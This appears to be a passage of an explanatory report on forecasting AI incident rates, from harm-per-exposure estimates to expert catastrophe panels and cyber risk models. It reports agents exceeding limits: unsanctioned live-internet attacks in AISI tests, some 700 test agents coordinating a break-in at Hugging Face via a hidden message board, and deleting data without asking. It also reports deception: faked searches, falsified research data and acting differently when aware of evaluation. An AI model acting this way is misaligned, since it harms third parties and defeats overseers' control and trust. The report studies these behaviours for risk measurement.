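In an invented example, a chatbot's use grows, its developer makes it safer, and journalists pay more attention to it:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 250 million | × 2.5 |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
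| Harms | 2,000 | 2,500 | × 1.25 |
| Share reported | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

Reports double although each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. Total harm still rises by a quarter, so a regulator might be right to act, but not because the chatbot has become more dangerous. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell this case from one in which use and the share of harms reported stayed the same and the harm rate doubled.

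Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of a known exposure the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Even with full access to company records, an analyst would have to choose a unit of exposure. In a hospital, the unit could be an AI system's output, a clinician's decision made with its help, or a patient visit in which the system is running. Suppose that AI contributes to 10 injuries in 1,000 visits and produces 20 outputs per visit. The rate is one injury per 100 visits, or one per 2,000 outputs. If the hospital sets the software to produce 40 outputs per visit and the number of injuries stays the same, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

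### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for telling whether a rise in harm comes from greater use or greater danger. An analyst first states who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm for two periods, using official records if they exist, indirect data if they don't, and expert judgment as a last resort. If experts can't narrow a figure to within a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

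Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the change in the harm rate. In this method, a trend is "escalating" if the harm rate rises while exposure grows or holds steady, and "mitigating" if exposure grows but the harm rate does not. If exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" when the harm rate rises and "receding" when the harm rate also falls. If the data can't support any of these labels, the trend is "unclassifiable".

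Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The harm is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages this or fails to discourage it. OpenAI had reported that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this to their estimates of American users of all chatbots, and got 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they assumed that 60 percent of responses were bad until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October:

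| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The trend is therefore "mitigating", even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. The AI Incident Database had only two matching incidents for 2024, both suicides, so it could not have shown either trend.

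The result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI ran its tests on especially difficult conversations, so the estimated number of bad responses is probably too high. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. They gave "mitigating" a 59 percent probability, "unclassifiable" 32 percent and "escalating" 10 percent, based on their own rough guesses of how far off each estimate might be.

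Yearly totals also hide when things changed. The researchers estimated 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Their assumptions give the number of harmful conversations per week:

January 2024: 34 million × 0.0015 × 0.60 = 30,600

December 2025: 243 million × 0.0015 × 0.08 = 29,200

So by their own figures, the harm had risen and then fallen back to about where it started. They acknowledge that the method can misidentify such a reversal as a steady trend.

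### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the main exception to the exposure problem, because companies count the miles they drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also requires companies to report certain crashes, whether or not a journalist hears about them. Mengesha and colleagues used these reports to calculate crash rates for the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
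|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 |

(They give 5.4 for 2025, probably because they used unrounded mileage.) Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the crash rate fell by about 42 percent. Most of the crashes damaged property without injuring anyone. The rates cannot show whether human drivers would have done better or worse on the same roads.

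Each year had more than 500 crashes, so chance has little effect on the rates. The mileage is less certain, because nobody had published an industry total for all of 2025. The researchers took the 170 million miles that Waymo, the largest operator, had driven since it began and divided them by its share of the industry. They estimated that share by averaging two figures, Waymo's 49 percent of miles and its 68 percent of reported crashes. A 49 percent share implies that the industry drove 234 million miles in 2025 and had 4.4 crashes per million miles, while a 68 percent share implies 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. The 68 percent figure is a poor guide to mileage, because a company's share of crashes matches its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's.

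The researchers assumed that each crash count could be off by a factor of 1.1 and each mileage estimate by a factor of 1.5, with 95 percent confidence. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

√(2 × ln(1.1)² + 2 × ln(1.5)²) = 0.589

e^0.589 = 1.80

The 2025 crash rate is 0.58 times the 2024 rate, and the 95 percent range for that ratio runs from 0.32 (0.58 / 1.80) to 1.04 (0.58 × 1.80). The crash rate probably fell, but the range barely includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

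These figures are enough for the kind of forecast that agencies make for trains and aircraft. If companies drove 400 million miles in a later year at the 2025 crash rate, they would report about 2,200 crashes. The two mileage estimates for 2025 would give forecasts of 1,700 and 3,000, a much wider range than chance alone would produce. Agencies could still learn little from the forecast about the risk of a rare disaster, such as a faulty update that made a whole fleet fail at once.

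### Assigning incidents to phases

A related proposal borrows from public health, where officials had to decide whether COVID-19 was spreading or receding before they had reliable case counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, define six phases for a type of AI incident:

- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly without effective controls
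- common and uncontrolled
- common but controlled
- rare because controls work

Their statistical model corrects the counts for late reports, exposure and media attention, and looks for points where the trend changes.

They tested the method on self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. If news reports were a good substitute for these records, both sources should put the same month in the same phase. They agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

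(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The monthly counts from the two sources were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for a delay of up to six months in the news reports did not raise the correlation much.

The phase model used news reports to classify self-driving cars as "rapid expansion" in February 2025, a phase the researchers define as incidents increasing faster than use. Mengesha and colleagues found the opposite for 2025 as a whole. The phase model had no mileage data after November 2024, so its results could not show whether incidents rose because the cars became more dangerous or because there were more of them.

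Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the model as one input. To show that this can work, they identified changes in California's exposure from the incident reports alone, such as when the operator Cruise expanded in 2022 and withdrew in 2023. This was a weak test because they already knew the history.

For deepfakes, the researchers had no measure of exposure like mileage, so they counted the stars that programmers had given eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. The adjusted number of incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. However, stars measure programmers' interest, not how many fakes people make or how many victims they target. Under the six-phase rules, the period after the jump counted as "common but controlled". The researchers changed this to "uncontrolled" because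 nobody had shown that any measure had lastingly reduced the risk. The new label may be correct, but it came from their judgment rather than the data.

### What mandatory reporting could add

A reporting requirement would make the incident count less dependent on journalists and volunteer contributors. It would help forecasters most if companies also had to report how much their systems are used, as California requires of self-driving car companies. An AI developer could report the number of conversations or completed tasks each quarter, broken down by type of use. Analysts could then calculate a harm rate without guessing the amount of use from surveys and web traffic.

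Current laws require much less than this. Those in the EU, California and New York mainly cover severe incidents at certain companies, and Mengesha and colleagues found that none requires the reports to be made public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no widely used system for near misses, so analysts have nothing like the NRC's precursor program to draw on.

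Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Harm that builds up slowly or affects many people slightly is even harder to detect. If a hiring program unfairly rejects thousands of applicants, few of them will know. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count those rejections as one incident or thousands, and changing that counting rule could change the count more than any change in safety.

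Deliberate misuse would remain the largest gap, because attackers don't report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate AI-assisted data breaches at large financial companies but judged the trend unclassifiable. In the best data they found, breaches at those companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organizations supplied data. Neither series showed how many breaches involved AI, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed.

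## Frontier AI agents: from test runs to expected incidents in use

Exposure is rarely known for public incident databases, but companies and institutes that test frontier AI can count the queries they send to a model and the tasks they give to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. But tests involve far fewer queries and tasks than the use that follows, and they often take place under different conditions.

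### A clean test and a billion queries

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each query and that the queries are independent. All n queries go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of failure per query | At least one failure in 1,000 test queries | Expected failures in a billion queries | At least one failure in a billion |
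|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1 million | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 1 | 63% |

A model that fails once in a million queries has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a test of 1,000 queries, but would fail about 1,000 times in a billion queries in use. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no failures rules out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. A model with that rate would fail 3 million times in a billion queries.

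A bigger test of the same kind doesn't help much when a single failure would be a disaster. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion queries below 5 percent, p has to be below about 1 in 20 billion. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take 58 billion test queries without a failure, many more than the billion queries in the deployment.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

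Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from each test query. Even if a query produces a harmless answer in a test, it may have a tiny probability of producing a harmful one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without waiting for the answer to appear. The researchers call this the elicitation probability of the query.

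Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. The method estimates how fast the maximum rises, using the extreme value statistics that other researchers applied to oil spills. It converts each probability p into a score s:

s = −ln(−ln(p))

Then it takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line through them:

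ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, the analyst extends the line to the score that only 1 query in n exceeds and converts that score back into a probability.

Two points are enough for an invented example. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1 percent have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as 10^(−z), z falls from 6 to 4 as the queries become ten times rarer. On a straight line, z shrinks by the same factor, here 2/3, with every further tenfold step:

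| Number of queries | z | Typical highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

On this curve it is about 12 percent for 100,000 queries, even though the worst query would typically produce a harmful answer only one time in 60.

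To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some errors were much larger than that, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, fitting a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

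Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 queries, were off by an average factor of 20. Forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, where the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 5 percentage points. That error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the model choose the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

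The experiments extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it that far. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when a model refuses, and a forecast based on ten values can't account for that.

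### Forecasts checked after release

A developer can avoid some of this problem by testing a new model on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the tools it used. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers check after the release by labeling real conversations the same way.

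The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In 13 cases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts. The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so these were not quite advance forecasts.

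Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

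The researchers also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall on their main statistical measure. It was more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

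Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Simulations are still likely to miss rare disasters. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

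OpenAI applied the same approach to coding agents before releasing its most capable model in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers reran 54,218 tasks that employees had given to earlier agents. An automated monitor flagged 34 actions by GPT-6 Astra that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and 73 by its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. If tasks are independent, chance would produce such a large gap less than one time in a thousand. The forecast for another million tasks of this kind would be

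34 / 54,218 × 1,000,000 = 627 flags

with an exact 95 percent interval of about 430 to 880 for the expected number.

The monitor found no actions in the highest category, misbehavior that forms part of a broader plan. The rule of three gives an upper limit for their rate of one in 18,000 tasks, or 55 in a million. The agents may also have behaved differently than they would in real work. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

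### Unrequested attacks in security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has published counts of much more serious behavior. In July 2026, it was testing whether agents could break into a simulated computer network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents also took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The investigation found no resulting harm.

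Ten in 122 is 8.2 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 4 to 15 percent. That average hides large differences between the seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

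If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the same behavior would have produced about 26 cases instead of 10. The intervals are also too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and material for others working on the same task, and later agents used them.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The task was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete without leaving the permitted network. The instructions listed some systems as off limits, but OpenAI noted that they did not explain what internet use was allowed. AISI said it could not tell how likely the behavior was in other settings.

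AISI then simulated this kind of situation, with language models imitating the internet and no real system at risk. An early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again turned off the filters. The main limitation, in AISI's view, was that the model may have noticed the simulation and acted differently because of it.

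The instructions affected the attack rate more than the choice of model did. In results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, AISI counted 60 attacks in 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and 2 in 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The change of wording reduced the rate by a factor of 30, while the two models' rates differed by a factor of less than five.

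To use such a rate in a forecast, an analyst has to estimate how often real tasks resemble the test and how often the safeguards fail. Suppose that a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month, that 1 in 10,000 has conditions like those in AISI's exercise, and that the filters miss 1 attack in 100:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.08 × 1/100 = 0.8 incidents a month

With AISI's interval of 4 to 15 percent, the forecast runs from 0.4 to 1.5 incidents. But if the share of similar tasks could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it runs from 0.08 to 8. More test runs would narrow the first range but not the second, which the company could narrow by examining a sample of its own tasks.

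### Seven hundred agents, one incident

All these calculations treat each agent as a separate trial, but agents can act together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack.

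An analyst who treated the agents as independent would calculate a participation rate of 58 percent, with an interval of only 56 to 61 percent. That would be a mistake. The agents shared information and were working on the same kind of task, so most of the 700 cases add little new evidence. A standard formula estimates the number of independent observations that n related ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

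Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' behavior, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always do the same thing. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 agents provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. If 6 of 10 independent agents had joined in, the interval would be 26 to 88 percent.

Agents' failures can be related even when the agents don't communicate. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, much as two generators of the same make can share a faulty part, so an unusual situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. A message board makes this worse because one agent's discovery can spread to the rest.

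Clustering changes a forecast even if the average stays the same. Suppose that a company expects 100 of its agents a year to take a seriously harmful action. If they fail in groups of g, the number of groups follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 100/g, and the variance of the number of failing agents is 100 × g:

| Agents failing together | Average failures per year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with none | 95% range for one year |
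|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | Practically zero | 81 to 120 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 0.005% | 40 to 170 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 37% | 0 to 300 |
| 700 | 100 | 265 | 87% | 0 to 700 |

If the agents fail 700 at a time, the company will have an incident about once every seven years. It has a 56 percent chance of going four years without one. After four such years, its managers could easily conclude that the forecast of 100 failures a year was absurd. So for the same average failure rate, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n overstates the chance of any incident and greatly understates the chance of a very large one.

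The average loss may also change. If 700 agents working together can break into a system that none could enter alone, the damage is more than 700 times that of a single failure. Multiplying the expected number of failing agents by the average loss from isolated failures would leave out the extra damage.

The tendency to cooperate also differs between models. OpenAI reran problems very similar to those in the Hugging Face incident and examined the agents' written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43 percent of a sample of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4 percent. If the newer model's agents are less likely to act together, a forecast would need a smaller group size as well as a new failure rate.

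### A new model changes the rate

A railroad's derailment rate changes slowly as it replaces cars and track, but an AI company can replace the model behind all its agents in a day. The record then comes from a system no longer in use.

AISI's hardest hacking test shows how abrupt the change can be. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By December, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Even 100 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put the upper limit on its success rate at 3 percent, would have been almost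 no help in predicting how its successor would perform.

This was a test of ability, and the models were following AISI's instructions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they ran without their usual safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a configuration error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. Because these conditions favored the models, the success rate doesn't carry over to real companies.

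New models don't become more dangerous in every respect. These results compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra:

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into AISI's simulated network when asked | 0% | 100% |
| Carried out an unrequested attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Seriously objectionable action in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

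In the last comparison, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found 36 cases in 100 runs with the older model and 17 in 10,000 with the newer one. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

No single multiplier would convert the old rates into the new ones, since one rises almost fivefold and another falls by a factor of more than 200. But the old rates still provide some information. Williams and colleagues found that 9 of the 20 misbehavior rates they tracked changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They warn against assuming the same stability when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

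An analyst can give the old record partial weight. Suppose that the old model had 20 incidents in 10 million tasks and that the new one has had 3 in its first 500,000. With a weight w between 0 and 1 for the old record, the estimated rate per million tasks is

(20 × w + 3) / (10 × w + 0.5)

Giving the old model's data full weight gives an estimate of 2.2 incidents per million, a weight of 0.1 gives 3.3, and ignoring the old model gives 6. The weight reflects a judgment about how similar the models are, and it can affect the estimate more than the incidents themselves do.

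More data would eventually make the weight unimportant. At the old rate, the first 500,000 tasks would have produced one incident on average, with an 8 percent chance of three or more, so three incidents are only moderate evidence that the new model is worse. If the company releases another model a few months later, it may never collect enough data on this one to find out.

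## Expert panels and risk models: forecasting AI catastrophes without a record

Testers can count how often AI agents misbehave, but no AI catastrophe is known to have happened. An analyst who needs the probability of one can ask a panel of experts, or split the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, as in the NRC's event trees. For AI, most of those step probabilities also come from experts.

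### A panel's forecasts to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked these groups between May 19 and June 10 how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent, while the public gave 35 percent.

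Assuming that such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035 and, apparently on the same assumption, 25 percent that it comes by 2031. For the experts, this works out at about 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. (Multiplying medians is only approximate.) An analyst can convert the 62 percent into a yearly rate:

−ln(1 − 0.62) / 24.5 years = 0.039 events a year

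That is one event in about 25 years. At a constant rate of 0.039 a year, the chance by the end of 2035 would also be 31 percent. The median answers therefore look like a forecast of a steady accident rate, even though AI and its uses are changing fast.

An impact assessment using this rate would also need an average loss, which the question's definition does little to establish. At the $11.8 million per life that the FAA used for its cockpit barriers, 50 deaths would be valued at $590 million, less than 1% of $100 billion. Multiplying the rate by $100 billion could therefore greatly overstate the expected loss.

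Forecasts are also hard to compare because their definitions differ. In October 2025, bettors on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 71 percent chance of such an incident by the end of 2030. This prediction market counts each death as $10 million in losses, so an incident could qualify with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These are twice the death threshold in the panel's question and a hundredth of its damage threshold.

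The institute also asked about an AI-related global catastrophe, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before the period ends. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast of a global AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
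|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get a single forecast, an analyst has to decide how likely each scenario is. With a 20 percent chance of rapid progress and an 80 percent chance of slow progress, the probability by 2050 is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

The medians hide large disagreements. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

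Experts' forecasts also diverge on questions other than extinction. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A larger panel would give a more stable median, but it would not remove the disagreement or the uncertainty.

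### 24 risks and one definition of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reports 272 experts' judgments about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

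In MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, catastrophes included more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The scale covered ten areas of harm, and experts were told to use the highest level that applied in any of them.

At the FAA's value per life, the threshold of 1 million deaths is equivalent to $11.8 trillion, or 118 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. A catastrophe in this study can therefore be a loss that builds up gradually, while the forecasts for trains and aircraft concerned individual accidents.

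The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
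|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing to release AI | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10 percent, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5 percent.

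For weapons and cyberattacks, mitigations reduce the probability by 43 percent. An impact assessment needs this kind of effectiveness figure, but the researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. "Business as usual" also leaves out precautions that companies and governments would add without a new rule, which a regulatory baseline would include.

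The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. They would narrow in a larger study even if all the experts made the same mistake.

The averages also depend on a few high answers. If nine experts say 2 percent and a tenth says 82 percent, the average is 10 percent but the median is 2. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. The institute's median expert gave only about 16 percent by 2031, even though its event could involve as few as 50 deaths. High answers may partly explain this gap, as may the Delphi definition, which also includes political harms and gradual losses. The people who chose to take part may also have been unusually worried. Of the 826 experts whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

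### What 18 chances of 10 percent add up to

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85

This rises to 93 percent with the published figures for the top five, 10 percent for each of the next 13 and 5 percent for each of the remaining six. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the result as the probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask the experts for that probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated.

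One reason is that the categories overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. The risks also have common causes, such as rapid progress or weak oversight. If a catastrophe in one category always came with one in every more likely category, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal the highest single figure, 21.5 percent.

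An invented example shows the effect of a weaker correlation. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the next five years turn out to be dangerous, in which case each of the 18 catastrophes has a 42 percent probability. Otherwise each has a 2 percent probability. The average for each risk is still 10 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is

0.2 × (1 − 0.58^18) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.98^18) = 0.44

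The expected number of categories with a catastrophe is 1.8 in both cases, because expected values can be added whether or not the events are related. Multiplying 1.8 by the cost of a catastrophe would still be wrong, since one disaster can fall into several categories.

Correlation also makes the panel's forecasts harder to disprove. The probability that none of the 18 catastrophes happens by September 2030 is 15 percent if they are independent, but 56 percent with the correlation in the invented example.

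### Multiplying the steps of an attack

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has tried the other approach. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model has the same basic equation:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

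The researchers chose the steps of an attack from a standard list of hacking tactics and multiplied the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance. They first estimated every factor without AI, mostly from crime data and case studies. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems from two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, up to a certain difficulty.

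One of the models covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation follows the same structure:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 20% |
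| Chance of getting in | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 20% |
| Chance of then gaining control | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 16% |
| Chance of then spreading | 60% | 65% | 1.08 | 7% |
| Chance of then stealing and encrypting data | 70% | 75% | 1.07 | 6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Yearly loss | $210 million | $658 million | 3.13 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than a quarter, but together the increases multiply the loss by 3.13. The last column shows each factor's share of that increase, using Murray and colleagues' method of dividing the logarithm of the factor's ratio by the logarithm of 3.13. In this example, keeping criminals out would matter more to a defender than stopping the final encryption.

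The experts also gave a range for every factor. For quantities such as damage, the researchers turned this into a PERT distribution, a smooth curve between a minimum and a maximum whose average gives the most likely value four times the weight of either end. If damage with AI could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1.9 million and is most likely $400,000, the average is

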